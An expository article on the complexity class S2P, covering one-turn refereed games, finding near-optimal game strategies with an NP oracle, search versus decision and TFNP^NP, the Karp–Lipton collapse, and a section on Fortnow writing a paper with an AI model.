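*Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games* (Ghosh and Watrous, 2020) states the general result as RG(1) = S2P, where RG(1) is the class of problems with a one-turn refereed game, meaning a one-round game with mixed strategies. *Parallel approximation of non-interactive zero-sum quantum games* (2008) points to a difference between the two definitions. In the standard definition of S2P, a prover's certificate must win even against an opponent who has read it, whereas the players of a refereed game never see each other's messages. Short lists remove this difference, because a player who would otherwise have to hide a random draw can instead publish 3,466 certificates and let the verifier average over them.

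The equality depends on the verifier sending nothing until the certificates arrive. If it may first send each prover a private question, the class becomes PSPACE, as Ghosh and Watrous report. They also consider players who send quantum states. When both do, nobody has found a good substitute for short lists, and the best known upper bound on the resulting class, QRG(1), is PSPACE. If one player must send a classical string, a version of the sampling argument still works for that player. Ghosh and Watrous use it to prove a smaller upper bound, ∃·PP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have short certificates that a PP computation can check.

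### Finding near-optimal strategies with an NP oracle

The proof that short lists exist does not show how to find them. Fortnow and colleagues gave a ZPP^NP algorithm that approximates the value of a succinct game to within any δ and finds a short, near-optimal list for each player, in time polynomial in 1/δ and the circuit size.

The algorithm imitates a repeated game in which the no-prover learns from its losses. Every column starts with weight 1. In each round:

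1. The no-prover's mixed strategy picks each column with probability proportional to its weight.
2. The yes-prover replies with a row that wins as often as possible against this mixed strategy. The algorithm adds the row to a list.
3. The algorithm multiplies the weight of every column that the row beats by a fixed number β below 1.

The third step is the *multiplicative-weights* update, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire analysed in 1999 for repeated games. They proved that with N columns, T rounds and β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln N / T)), the no-prover's average loss exceeds that of the best single column in hindsight by at most ε = 3√(ln N / T). For 2^100 columns and ε = 0.1, this takes 62,384 rounds, with β about 0.955.

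Near-optimal strategies for both players follow from this bound. Let ℓ be the yes-prover's average payoff over the T rounds. The yes-prover gives a best reply in each round, so it earns at least v each time, and ℓ ≥ v. By Freund and Schapire's theorem, every column loses to at least a fraction ℓ − ε of the listed rows, so a random row from the list guarantees the yes-prover at least ℓ − ε ≥ v − ε. The no-prover's near-optimal strategy is the average of its T mixed strategies. No row earns more than ℓ against this average, because the reply in each round was at least as good as that row. Moreover, ℓ ≤ v + ε, since otherwise a random row from the list would guarantee the yes-prover more than v.

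In matching pennies with β = 0.9, both columns start with weight 1. Suppose the yes-prover replies with heads, which beats the heads column and lowers its weight to 0.9. The no-prover now plays tails with probability 1/1.9, or about 0.526, so the best reply is tails. That lowers the tails column's weight to 0.9 too, and the cycle repeats. The yes-prover's list is half heads and half tails, which is optimal. The no-prover's average strategy plays tails with probability about 0.513, so the yes-prover wins against it with probability at most 0.513, compared with the game's value of 0.5. A β closer to 1 would reduce the difference.

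If β were 0, the update would discard every column that a listed row beats, as Cai's algorithm does when it samples from the unbeaten columns. With β above 0, a column that has lost once can still matter later, which allows the algorithm to handle games whose value is strictly between 0 and 1.

The 2^100 column weights are too many to write out, but the list of rows and the circuit determine all of them. A column's weight is β^h, where h is the number of listed rows that beat it. Even after 62,384 rounds, the list takes up only about 6.2 million bits.

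To draw a column with the right probability, the algorithm gives each column a number of tickets proportional to its weight. If β = 9/10, then after two rounds a column has 100 tickets if neither row beats it, 90 if one does and 81 if both do. A polynomial-time program can check whether a pair of column and ticket number is valid, so the algorithm can use Bellare and colleagues' method for sampling witnesses with an NP oracle to draw a valid pair uniformly at random. It then discards the ticket number and keeps the column.

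**Finding a reply.** The algorithm uses nearly best replies because nobody knows how to find exactly best ones within these limits. If every reply is within σ of the best, the final strategies lose at most a further σ. To find a reply, the algorithm samples columns from the no-prover's current strategy and asks the NP oracle whether some row beats at least w of them. Binary search finds the largest such w, and further queries find the row bit by bit. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over all rows, with high probability every row does about as well against a polynomial-size sample as against the full strategy, so the row that does best on the sample is nearly best overall.

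An unlucky sample could lead to an undetected bad reply, so the algorithm tests its output at the end. It already has a list of rows for the yes-prover from the rounds. It also draws a list of columns from the no-prover's average strategy and computes an estimate w of the value. It then asks the NP oracle whether any column loses to less than a fraction w − δ/2 of the listed rows, and whether any row beats more than a fraction w + δ/2 of the listed columns. If both answers are no, the first list proves that the value is at least w − δ/2, and the second proves that it is at most w + δ/2. If either answer is yes, the algorithm reports failure, so an unlucky sample can cause a failure but never a wrong result, as in Cai's algorithm.

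The running time is polynomial but very large. For 100-bit certificates and δ = 0.1, the error allowances in the proof lead to about nine million rounds, with roughly 2.6 million samples per round to keep the total chance of a bad sample near 1%.

Approximating the value to within 1/4 is enough to decide an S2P game, so the algorithm gives a second proof of Cai's theorem. Its list of rows also has a stronger guarantee, since when the value is 1 and δ is 1/4, every column loses to at least three quarters of the listed rows, while Cai's list guarantees only one such row.

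When the rows are circuits, that majority can be used to find a small circuit equivalent to a given circuit C on n-bit inputs. The yes-prover submits a circuit of size i, the no-prover submits an input, and the yes-prover wins if the circuit agrees with C on that input. Run the algorithm for i = 1, 2, 3, ... and stop at the first size where, on every input, more than half of the listed circuits agree with C. Their majority vote is then equivalent to C. The search stops by i = s, the size of the smallest equivalent circuit, because that circuit is an all-1 row. Fortnow and colleagues derive an equivalent circuit of size O(ns + n log n) in this way and credit the result to Bshouty and others. Finding the exact minimum size is a question of the Sigma2P form.

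Lipton and Young studied the no-prover's side of the same contest, with an arbitrary language L in place of C. They showed that if the smallest circuit deciding L on n-bit inputs has size at least 27ns, then for large n there is a list of 9s inputs, called an anti-checker, on which every circuit of size s errs on at least one sixth of the entries. This is surprising because the assumption directly implies only that each circuit of size s errs on at least one of the 2^n inputs.

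Lipton and Young had earlier shown that near-optimal strategies can be found in Sigma2P by guessing both lists and checking each with one oracle query. Since SGV is in promise-S2P, the theorem of Hirsch and Volkovich that P^prS2P ⊆ P^prSBP gives a deterministic algorithm for SGV that uses only approximate counting. A deterministic algorithm for SGV with an NP oracle would imply the circuit lower bound for EXP^NP.

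### Exact, multiplicative and additive approximation

The kind of accuracy required changes the problem a great deal:

| task | example of values to distinguish | complexity |
|---|---|---|
| additive error 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.7 | complete for promise-S2P |
| multiplicative error 10% | 0 and 2^-100 | in PSPACE, Pi2P-hard |
| exact value | 1/2 and 1/2 − 2^-100 | EXP-complete |

An algorithm can compute the exact value in exponential time by writing out the whole matrix and solving the game by linear programming, which takes time polynomial in the size of the matrix. Joan Feigenbaum, Daphne Koller and Peter Shor proved in 1995 that computing the exact value is EXP-hard. Fortnow and colleagues gave a different proof, which turns a circuit of *and* and *or* gates with fixed inputs into a game whose value determines the circuit's output.

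The yes-prover makes a claim about one wire, such as "wire w carries 1". The no-prover chooses a check, and the payoff to the yes-prover is 1, 0 or −1.

- For two wires u and v, the payoff is −1 for a claim about u and 1 for a claim about v.
- For an input wire, the payoff is −1 for a false claim about it.
- For the output wire, the payoff is −1 for the claim that it carries 0.
- If w is the *or* of u and v, the payoff is −1 for "w carries 1" and 1 for "u carries 1" or "v carries 1".
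- If w is the *and* of u and v, there are two checks. Both pay −1 for "w carries 1", and each pays 1 for the claim that one of the two inputs carries 1.

If the circuit outputs 1, the yes-prover can pick a wire at random and tell the truth about it, and its average payoff is at least 0 on every check. Now suppose the circuit outputs 0 and the yes-prover still averages at least 0 on every check. The checks on pairs of wires force it to speak about all wires equally often, and the input checks force it to tell the truth about the inputs. The gate checks then prevent it, one gate after another, from claiming 1 for a wire that carries 0. So it must claim 0 whenever it speaks about the output wire, which makes its average on the output check negative, a contradiction. The value is therefore at least 0 if and only if the circuit outputs 1.

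An exponential-time computation corresponds to a circuit with exponentially many wires, regular enough that a small circuit can compute the payoffs. In a circuit with m wires that outputs 0, the truthful strategy loses only 1/m on the output check and nothing elsewhere, so the value lies between −1/m and 0. When m is 2^100, that loss is far too small for any SGV algorithm to detect, which is how the exact problem can be so much harder. The original 1995 proof, which Ianovski adapts to games defined by a Boolean formula, uses a similar game in which one player names a fact about a machine's computation and the other names a rule that the computation must obey.

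A multiplicative approximation with constant error ε is an estimate w of the value v that satisfies (1 − ε)v ≤ w ≤ (1 + ε)v. Fortnow and colleagues observe that Michael Luby and Noam Nisan's parallel algorithm (1993) for linear programs with positive coefficients computes such an estimate in polynomial space when scaled up to exponentially large matrices. They left open whether the estimate can be computed within the polynomial hierarchy.

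The second level very probably is not. Let L be any language in Pi2P, so that x is in L exactly when for every z there is a y that passes a polynomial-time test R(x, y, z). Consider the game in which the yes-prover submits y, the no-prover submits z, and the yes-prover wins if the test passes.

If x is in L, every column contains a 1. A yes-prover that picks y uniformly from the 2^n strings then wins with probability at least 2^-n against every column, so the value is positive. If x is not in L, some column is all 0s, so the value is 0.

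A multiplicative approximation with error ε < 1 is 0 exactly when the true value is 0. An algorithm that computes one for any constant ε < 1 therefore decides L, so the approximation problem is Pi2P-hard. If the problem were in Sigma2P, then Pi2P would be contained in Sigma2P and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to Sigma2P. An additive approximation does not distinguish 0 from 2^-n, and its complexity is correspondingly lower.

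The difference in complexity between computing a game's value exactly and approximating it depends on how much the players can hide from each other. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) compares referees that must separate winning probabilities of at least 2/3 from those of at most 1/3 with referees that need only a threshold at 1/2. In polynomially long games where the players see every move, both kinds of referee recognise exactly PSPACE. When each player sees and remembers only its own exchanges with the referee, the 1/2 threshold gives EXP. With the gap between 2/3 and 1/3, the class is S2P if the players submit one certificate each, PSPACE if the referee first asks each of them one question, and EXP if there are polynomially many rounds, by a theorem of Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian.

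### Covering many elements with few sets

Fortnow and colleagues found a second promise-S2P-complete problem, one that does not involve games. In Succinct Set Cover, which Umans introduced in 1999, a circuit takes an element's n-bit name and a set's m-bit name and computes whether the element belongs to the set. A *cover* is a collection of sets that together contain every element. Deciding whether k sets can form a cover is a Sigma2P problem. The promise-S2P-complete problem is an approximate version, in which the task is to distinguish inputs with a cover of k sets from inputs where every cover needs more than about k · n/log₂ n sets.

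In the hardness proof, the rows of an S2P matrix are sets and its columns are elements. If a row is all 1s, its set alone covers every element, and if a column is all 0s, no cover exists because its element belongs to no set.

For membership, the yes-prover names k sets. The no-prover sends a list of elements and wins if the k sets miss at least one of them. When n = m = 16 and k = 3, for example, n/log₂ n is 4, so the verifier must distinguish inputs with a cover of 3 sets from inputs where no 12 sets form a cover. On such a no-instance, some element is missed by at least 1/16 of all triples of sets. If every element were missed by fewer than 1/16 of the triples, four independent random triples would all miss a given element with probability below 2^-16. By a union bound over the 2^16 elements, some four triples would then form a cover of at most 12 sets, which is a contradiction.

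The no-prover adds that element to its list, crosses off every triple that misses it, and repeats the argument on the remaining triples. Each step removes at least 1/16 of the triples that remain. There are 2^48 triples at the start, so none is left after 516 steps, and the 516 listed elements together refute every triple the yes-prover could name.

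## Finding a winning certificate versus deciding who has one

Deciding an S2P problem means determining which prover has an irrefutable certificate, while the search problem is to find such a certificate. In NP, search is often no harder than decision, but for S2P it appears to be much harder.

### Search and decision in NP

An algorithm that can only test whether formulas are satisfiable can still find a satisfying assignment one bit at a time, because fixing a variable leaves another formula that it can test. Theorists say that search *reduces to decision* for SAT.

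Computational Complexity's *Search versus Decision* (2019) lists other cases. Graph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same up to renaming their nodes, and its search version also reduces to decision. To test whether node u of one network can be matched with node v of the other, an algorithm can attach a large cluster of new nodes to each and check whether the resulting networks are isomorphic. Factoring probably has no such reduction. A polynomial-time algorithm can tell whether a number is composite, but nobody knows one that finds its factors. For Nash equilibria, decision is trivial because every finite game has an equilibrium, yet finding one seems hard.

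According to *On the Computational Power of Extensional ESO* (2025), Mihir Bellare and Shafi Goldwasser proved that search does not reduce to decision for some language in NP unless EE = NEE, that is, unless guessing adds no power to doubly exponential-time algorithms. Many polynomial-time checks can define the same language, and under that paper's definition, search needs to reduce to decision for only one of them. This freedom to choose the check also matters for S2P.

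### A hidden row

In the following game each prover has four certificates, written as two bits:

| yes-prover ↓ / no-prover → | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Row 10 is the only irrefutable certificate. The method for SAT would first check whether some irrefutable row starts with 0, which depends only on the matrix formed by rows 00 and 01. That smaller matrix has neither an all-1 row nor an all-0 column, so it breaks the promise, and a subroutine for S2P games may return either yes or no. If it returns yes, the search ends at row 00 or row 01, both of which are refutable.

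A collectively irrefutable set is easy to find here, because any two rows form one. Rows 00 and 01, for example, each lose to a single column, and those columns are different, so together the rows prove that the answer is yes. If a matrix with 2^100 rows had the same pattern, any two rows would still be enough, but an algorithm that tested rows one at a time would need about 2^99 tests on average to find the irrefutable one.

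Cai already remarked in 2001 that the ZPP^NP algorithm for S2P can accept correctly without having found the witness that the definition promises.

### Total search problems with an NP oracle

A search problem is *total* if every input has a solution. Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class TFNP in 1991 for total problems whose solutions are short and easy to check. Factoring belongs to it, since every whole number above 1 has a prime factorisation. TFNP^NP is the corresponding class in which the checker may use an NP oracle. A relation R(x, w), read as "w is a solution for x", is in TFNP^NP if:

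- every x has at least one w such that R(x, w) holds;
- the length of w is at most a polynomial in the length of x;
- a polynomial-time algorithm with an NP oracle decides whether R(x, w) holds.

For example, we can ask for a Boolean function on 20 bits that no circuit of at most 1,024 two-input gates computes. A solution is the function's truth table, a string of 2^20 = 1,048,576 bits. The input gives the table's length in unary, so an algorithm has time to write the table. A solution must exist because there are 2^1,048,576 tables but fewer than 2^25,000 such circuits. We can check a proposed table with one NP query about whether some circuit of that size computes it.

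A randomised algorithm solves this problem easily, since nearly every truth table qualifies. But nobody knows a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm for it, even with an NP oracle. If such an algorithm could find, for every k, the truth table of a k-bit function that no circuit of 2^(k/2) gates computes, then some problem in E^NP would need exponential-size circuits.

### The equivalence

In December 2025, Fortnow published a proof that finding an irrefutable certificate for an S2P game is equivalent to TFNP^NP, meaning that every search problem of either kind reduces to one of the other kind.

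One direction follows from the definitions. Every input to an S2P game has an irrefutable certificate for one of the provers, so the search problem is total, and one NP query can check a proposed certificate.

For the other direction, let R be a relation in TFNP^NP, and let M be the polynomial-time algorithm that checks solutions by asking an NP oracle about formulas. Given x, the yes-prover submits

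- a proposed solution w;
- a list of answers to the questions that M asks when it checks w;
- a satisfying assignment for every "yes" on the list.

The no-prover submits a question number j and an assignment for the j-th formula. This assignment refutes the j-th answer if that answer is "no" but the assignment satisfies the formula. The yes-prover wins if M accepts w when run with the listed answers, every attached assignment is valid, and the no-prover's assignment does not refute the j-th answer.

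Since R is total, the yes-prover can submit a solution with the correct answers, and no column beats this certificate. Conversely, suppose a certificate is irrefutable. Its "yes" answers are correct because it includes valid assignments. Its "no" answers are also correct, because otherwise some column would contain an assignment that refutes one of them. So M accepts w with the correct answers, and w is a solution. An algorithm that finds an irrefutable certificate can read a solution from it.

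This game resembles the protocol for P^NP, in which each prover submits a full list of answers. Here the game decides the language of all strings, so the yes-prover is always right and the no-prover only attacks the yes-prover's list. Deciding which prover can win is therefore trivial, but finding the winning certificate is as hard as solving R.

In the example of truth tables, M asks one question and accepts if the answer is "no". In effect, the yes-prover submits a table, the no-prover submits a circuit of at most 1,024 gates, and the no-prover wins if the circuit computes the table. The irrefutable rows are the tables that no such circuit computes. Any two different tables are collectively irrefutable, because a circuit computes only one table. For example, the all-0s and all-1s tables are collectively irrefutable, although each has a tiny circuit that computes it.

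### What follows if search reduces to decision

Fortnow derived the corollary that if search reduces to decision for S2P, then Sigma2P ∩ Pi2P lies in ZPP^NP. The two classes would then be equal, since ZPP^NP is known to lie in Sigma2P ∩ Pi2P.

To prove it, suppose an algorithm can find irrefutable certificates by asking questions about S2P languages. By Cai's theorem, a ZPP^NP algorithm can answer those questions, so it can find the certificates. Let L be any language in Sigma2P ∩ Pi2P. Membership in Sigma2P gives a polynomial-time test A such that x is in L exactly when some y makes A(x, y, z) accept for every z. Membership in Pi2P gives a polynomial-time test B such that x is *not* in L exactly when some y makes B(x, y, z) accept for every z.

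Exactly one of the two tests has a string that passes for every z. Finding such a string is a total search problem, and one NP query checks a proposed solution, so the problem is in TFNP^NP. By the equivalence, the ZPP^NP algorithm can solve it, and we can then tell whether x is in L from which test the string passes.

A direct game shows the same thing without lists of oracle answers. The yes-prover submits a string y labelled A or B, the no-prover submits z, and the yes-prover wins if y passes the labelled test against z. The matrix always has an all-1 (irrefutable) row, so the yes-prover can always win. Whether x is in L depends on the label of that row. A collectively irrefutable set does not determine this label, because the set may contain rows with both labels, and even a set with only A rows may contain no irrefutable row.

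The corollary is evidence that search does not reduce to decision for S2P, but it is only as strong as the belief that Sigma2P ∩ Pi2P is larger than ZPP^NP. The proof of the corollary still works when all machines receive the same oracle, and Buhrman and Fortnow's oracle separates those two classes. Any proof that search does reduce to decision would therefore have to use a fact that fails relative to that oracle.

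### A stronger conclusion for promise problems

Fortnow describes finding an S2P certificate as complete for TFNP^NP. His proof uses a different verifier for each problem in the class, so it does not give one total problem to which all the others reduce. Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2018), in *Towards a unified complexity theory of total functions*, note that TFNP appears to have no complete problem. Making the verifier part of the input would give a single problem, but only a promise problem, since some verifiers produce matrices without a full line.

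Chakaravarthy and Roy proved that if a ZPP^NP algorithm could find irrefutable certificates in this promise version, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to BPP^NP. They called the proof a simple observation.

Such an algorithm must find an all-1 row in *any* matrix that has one. Suppose we want to know whether a given circuit has an equivalent with at most 50 gates. Let the rows be circuits with at most 50 gates and the columns inputs, with a 1 wherever the row's circuit agrees with the given one. If an equivalent circuit exists, its row is all 1s, so the promise holds and the algorithm must output an all-1 row. Otherwise the algorithm may output anything, but one NP query shows that the output is not an all-1 row. The same method decides every Sigma2P problem, which puts Sigma2P, and therefore the whole polynomial hierarchy, in BPP^NP.

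Fortnow's corollary makes a weaker assumption, because it concerns only verifiers whose matrices have a full line on every input. This excludes the verifier for the 50-gate question. The conclusion is correspondingly weaker, an equality between two classes rather than a collapse of the whole hierarchy.

### Choosing an easier verifier

The hardness in both results depends on the verifier, and a language can have several. In the game with labelled strings, the language contains every string, so a verifier that ignores both certificates and always names the yes-prover as the winner also decides it. Under that verifier, every row is irrefutable.

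Every S2P language has a verifier for which a ZPP^NP algorithm can find irrefutable certificates. Fortnow and colleagues use this verifier for succinct zero-sum games. It takes a list of certificates from each prover, runs the original verifier on every pair, and goes with the majority result. Their algorithm finds a list for the correct prover in which most certificates beat any given opposing certificate. The list therefore wins the majority against any opposing list, which makes it irrefutable in the new game.

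In the four-by-four matrix above, rows 00, 01 and 11 form such a list. Every column loses to at least two of them, so the list wins at least two thirds of the plays whatever the no-prover submits, even though it doesn't include row 10. The list is of little use in the original game, where the yes-prover may submit only one certificate, because each of the three rows loses to some column.

Chakaravarthy and Roy credit Cai with a ZPP^NP algorithm that finds "strong irrefutable certificates", and they use ideas from it to compute near-optimal strategies for zero-sum games.

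### How Fortnow wrote the paper with an AI model

Fortnow wrote the 2025 paper using Google's AI model Gemini 3 Pro. He described the process in a section of *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026), a collection of case studies mostly from Google researchers. The philosopher Eamon Duede had argued in a talk that if AI makes papers easier to write, researchers will publish less important results. In *The Little Theorems* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow replied that small results should come out and that people could sort them later, probably with AI. He then picked a theorem of his own that he had never written up.

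Fortnow worked in Antigravity, a Google programming environment, and used eight prompts, not counting two requests to compile the document. The first prompt stated the theorem and asked for a plan of the paper. He had expected to walk the model through the proof, but it found one without his help. He notes that the theorem is not technically difficult.

The model's first proof of the corollary was flawed because it assumed that Sigma2P ∩ Pi2P lies in S2P, which is an open question. If that were true, Cai's theorem would put Sigma2P ∩ Pi2P in ZPP^NP, and the assumption about search and decision would be unnecessary. Fortnow pointed out the error and said the argument should instead reduce Sigma2P ∩ Pi2P to TFNP^NP, and the model corrected the proof. In later prompts he asked it to replace phrases such as "it is known" with details and to spell out the game used in the main proof.

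Fortnow edited the text lightly before posting it. He states in the acknowledgment that the results are his, that the model generated most of the paper, and that he takes full responsibility for the contents. In the Google report, he compares the experience to advising a graduate student on a first paper and says it felt wrong, "like I cheated somehow".

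## The collapse to S2P if SAT has small circuits

S2P is important in large part because the polynomial hierarchy equals S2P if SAT has polynomial-size circuits. The proof uses a one-round game in which the yes-prover's certificate is a circuit.

### The Karp–Lipton theorem

In 1980 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved that if NP is contained in P/poly, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level. The hypothesis is equivalent to SAT having polynomial-size circuits, because every NP problem reduces to SAT. According to Hirsch and Volkovich, Karp and Lipton credited Michael Sipser with bringing the collapse down to the second level.

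The hypothesis that SAT has small circuits is weaker than P = NP, which would give a single fast algorithm for formulas of every length. A proof that P differs from NP would therefore not rule out small circuits.

Most theorists believe that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. If they are right, the Karp–Lipton theorem implies that SAT has no polynomial-size circuits. Nobody has proved this unconditionally, and doing so would also show that P differs from NP, because every problem in P has polynomial-size circuits.

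If P equalled NP, the collapse would be easy to prove, since a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT could remove the quantifiers one at a time. If SAT only has small circuits, the machine doesn't have the right circuit for its input length built in. A prover has to supply the circuit, and the machine needs a way to handle a wrong one.

### From deciding to finding

SAT is *self-reducible*, because fixing a variable leaves a smaller formula of the same kind. We can therefore search for a satisfying assignment one variable at a time, and a circuit can carry out this search. Let D be a circuit that decides whether formulas of up to m bits are satisfiable. A new circuit C works on a formula as follows.

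1. It applies D to the formula. If D outputs 0, C reports that it found no assignment.
2. It sets the first variable to 1 and applies D to the result. If D outputs 1, C keeps this value, and otherwise it sets the variable to 0. It then treats the other variables in the same way.
3. It evaluates the original formula on the assignment it has built, and outputs the assignment only if it satisfies the formula.

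For a formula with 100 variables, C contains 101 copies of D and some simple wiring, so it is still of polynomial size.

If D is correct, the check in step 3 always succeeds. If D is faulty, C may miss a satisfying assignment, but it never outputs a wrong one. Any error by C therefore has a short proof, consisting of a formula on which C finds no assignment and an assignment that satisfies it. So one query to an NP oracle is enough to test whether C is correct on all formulas of a given length.

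### Sengupta's proof

In 2000 Samik Sengupta noticed that a standard proof of the Karp–Lipton theorem gives a collapse to S2P. Cai published the argument in the language of competing provers.

Let L be any language in Pi2P. Then x is in L exactly when for every u there is a w such that (x, u, w) passes a polynomial-time test. For fixed x and u, deciding whether such a w exists is an NP problem, so a polynomial-time algorithm can convert x and u into a formula φ_u that is satisfiable exactly when such a w exists.

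- The no-prover submits a string u.
- The yes-prover submits a circuit C that takes a formula and outputs an assignment.
- The verifier computes φ_u and runs C on it. The yes-prover wins if the output satisfies φ_u.

Suppose x is in L. If SAT has small circuits, the yes-prover can submit a circuit that finds a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula of the relevant length. Every φ_u is satisfiable because x is in L, so the circuit succeeds whatever the no-prover submits.

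Suppose x is not in L. Then φ_u is unsatisfiable for some u, and the no-prover submits that u. No circuit can output a satisfying assignment for an unsatisfiable formula, so this u is irrefutable.

Only the yes-case uses the hypothesis. The verifier does not have to confirm that C is correct in general, because it checks the one answer it uses. But it does need a bound on the size of C, and the hypothesis guarantees that some polynomial bound is large enough.

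In a Pi2P game, the yes-prover sees u before choosing w. In the one-round game it cannot see u, so it must submit a plan for replying to every possible u. For a 100-bit u, a table of these replies would have about 10^30 entries. If SAT has small circuits, a small circuit can compute the replies instead, so the yes-prover gains nothing from moving second.

Cai traces the underlying proof to John Hopcroft (1981) and calls it the "book" proof, after Paul Erdős's idea of a book of perfect proofs. Hopcroft's version shows that Pi2P lies in Sigma2P by guessing a circuit C and checking that it succeeds for every u. In a general Sigma2P game, the u that refutes C may depend on C. Sengupta observed that here the same u refutes every C, because no circuit can find a satisfying assignment for an unsatisfiable φ_u.

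### A small example

Consider the statement that for every u1 and u2 there are w1 and w2 that meet three conditions:

- w1 and w2 differ;
- u1 or w1 is true;
- u2 or w2 is true, or u1 is false.

If u1 is 0, the second condition forces w1 to be 1, so the reply must be 10. If u1 is 1 and u2 is 0, the third condition forces w2 to be 1, so the reply must be 01. If both are 1, either reply works. The following table shows three of the circuits the yes-prover could submit.

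| yes-prover's circuit ↓ / no-prover's u → | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always reply 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| always reply 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| reply 01 if u1 is 1, otherwise 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No fixed reply works against every u, but the circuit in the last row does. Its only gate negates u1 to give w1. In the general proof, the yes-prover submits a circuit for SAT rather than one designed for this particular statement, and the verifier substitutes the no-prover's u into the conditions before running the circuit. For u = 10, the conditions reduce to "w1 and w2 differ, and w2 is true", and the circuit returns 01.

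Without the words "or u1 is false" in the third condition, if u is 00, then w1 and w2 must both be true and also differ, which is impossible. The column for 00 is then all 0s, so the no-prover wins by playing 00 against any circuit. The no-prover's other three strings are still refutable.

### From Pi2P to the whole hierarchy

The game shows that Pi2P lies in S2P if SAT has small circuits. S2P is closed under complement, so it then also contains Sigma2P. Since S2P lies inside both classes, all three are equal.

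The higher levels then collapse one at a time. A Sigma3P statement has the form "there is a y such that for every u there is a w ...". The part after "there is a y" is a Pi2P statement about x and y. Since Pi2P = Sigma2P, we can rewrite it as a Sigma2P statement, which begins with "there is". The two "there is" quantifiers merge into one, leaving a Sigma2P statement. Repeating this step reduces every higher level to Sigma2P = S2P, so PH = S2P.

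### The collapse to ZPP^NP and learning a circuit

In the 1990s, Johannes Köbler and Osamu Watanabe made the first improvement on the collapse to the second level, lowering it to ZPP^NP. They used an algorithm by Nader Bshouty, Richard Cleve and others that learns a circuit from counterexamples to its guesses. A randomised machine with an NP oracle can use this algorithm to find a circuit for SAT if a small one exists.

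Fortnow, Pavan and Sengupta, in *Proving SAT does not have Small Circuits*, give a version of this algorithm for formulas of n bits and circuits of size at most s. The algorithm keeps a list of satisfiable formulas, each with a satisfying assignment. A *candidate* is a circuit of size at most s that, once converted from deciding satisfiability to finding assignments, succeeds on every formula on the list. Each round has three steps.

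1. Draw 36n candidates at random, using the NP oracle. If there are no candidates, stop, because no circuit of size s decides SAT at this length.
2. Combine the candidates into one circuit that takes a majority vote. Ask the oracle whether this circuit fails on any satisfiable formula of n bits. If it does not, output it and stop.
3. Otherwise find such a formula and a satisfying assignment bit by bit, and add them to the list.

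Each new formula very probably eliminates at least a third of the candidates. To see why, consider a formula on which more than two thirds of the candidates succeed. The majority of a random sample of 36n candidates fails on it with probability at most 2e^(−2n). There are at most 2^n formulas of n bits, so the probability that the majority fails on any formula of this kind is at most

2^n · 2e^(−2n).

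The majority fails on the formula found in step 3, so with high probability at most two thirds of the candidates succeed on it. The rest are no longer candidates in the next round.

For example, let n = 20 and let s be 1,024 two-input gates. Fewer than 2^25,000 circuits have this size, and the algorithm draws 720 candidates per round. If each round eliminates at least a third of the candidates, none remain after 43,000 rounds. By the bound above, each round goes wrong with probability at most about 10^-11, so the chance that any of them does is below one in a million. If a circuit of size s decides SAT, it always remains a candidate, so the algorithm must stop earlier. It then outputs the majority vote of 720 candidates, a larger circuit that the oracle has confirmed to be correct.

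Cai's algorithm for S2P games has the same structure, but uses the two provers' certificates in place of formulas and circuits. Fortnow and colleagues also obtain a learner for SAT circuits as a corollary of their algorithm for succinct zero-sum games.

With a correct circuit for SAT, one more query decides any Pi2P problem. The query is whether the circuit fails to find a satisfying assignment of φ_u for some u. If it does, φ_u is unsatisfiable and x is not in L. So if SAT has small circuits, Pi2P lies in ZPP^NP, and the hierarchy collapses to ZPP^NP by the same steps as before. The machine never gives a wrong answer, because it first uses the oracle to check the circuit.

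### How Cai's theorem ordered the two collapses

When Sengupta made his observation, nobody knew whether either collapse implied the other. A year later, Cai's theorem showed that a collapse to S2P implies a collapse to ZPP^NP. The simple argument from the early 1980s therefore gives a stronger result than the later one based on learning. Lipton (2010), in *a problem with proving problems are hard*, calls the improvement to S2P huge and credits it to Cai, but Cai attributes the collapse to Sengupta in his own paper.

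If SAT has small circuits, then S2P, ZPP^NP and Sigma2P ∩ Pi2P are all the same class, so the original theorem and Sengupta's describe the same collapse. Sengupta's is stronger because it lets us conclude that SAT has no small circuits from a weaker assumption. The original theorem requires the hierarchy to extend beyond Sigma2P ∩ Pi2P, while Sengupta's only requires it to extend beyond S2P, which could be true even if the hierarchy stopped at ZPP^NP.

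A further collapse to P^NP would need a proof that does not relativise, since Cai points out that it fails in relativised worlds constructed by Hans Heller and Christopher Wilson. In Wilson's world, every P^NP language has linear-size circuits but some S2P languages do not. SAT therefore has small circuits there, and the hierarchy equals S2P but not P^NP. Sengupta's argument relativises, and theorists have since adapted it to prove collapses to classes inside S2P.

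### If one NP query is as good as two

The hierarchy also collapses to S2P under a hypothesis about queries to an NP oracle. A polynomial-time machine can decide whether a formula F is unsatisfiable and another formula G is satisfiable with two NP queries, and nobody knows how to do it with one. The *two queries problem* is the question of what would follow if every yes/no problem that a polynomial-time machine can decide with two NP queries could be decided with one.

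Suppose one query to SAT is as powerful as two. Mark Krentel showed in 1988 that if this holds for problems with longer outputs, then P = NP. Yes/no problems have been harder to analyse. Jim Kadin showed in the same year that if it holds for them, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. Several authors lowered the collapse without reaching Sigma2P. Fortnow, Pavan and Sengupta then proved that the hierarchy would equal S2P.

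Kadin's method relies on distinguishing easy formulas from hard ones. Under the hypothesis, a polynomial-time program can convert each pair of formulas (F, G) into a single formula H with a plus or minus sign. The statement "F is unsatisfiable and G is satisfiable" then holds exactly when H is satisfiable if the sign is plus, and exactly when H is unsatisfiable if the sign is minus.

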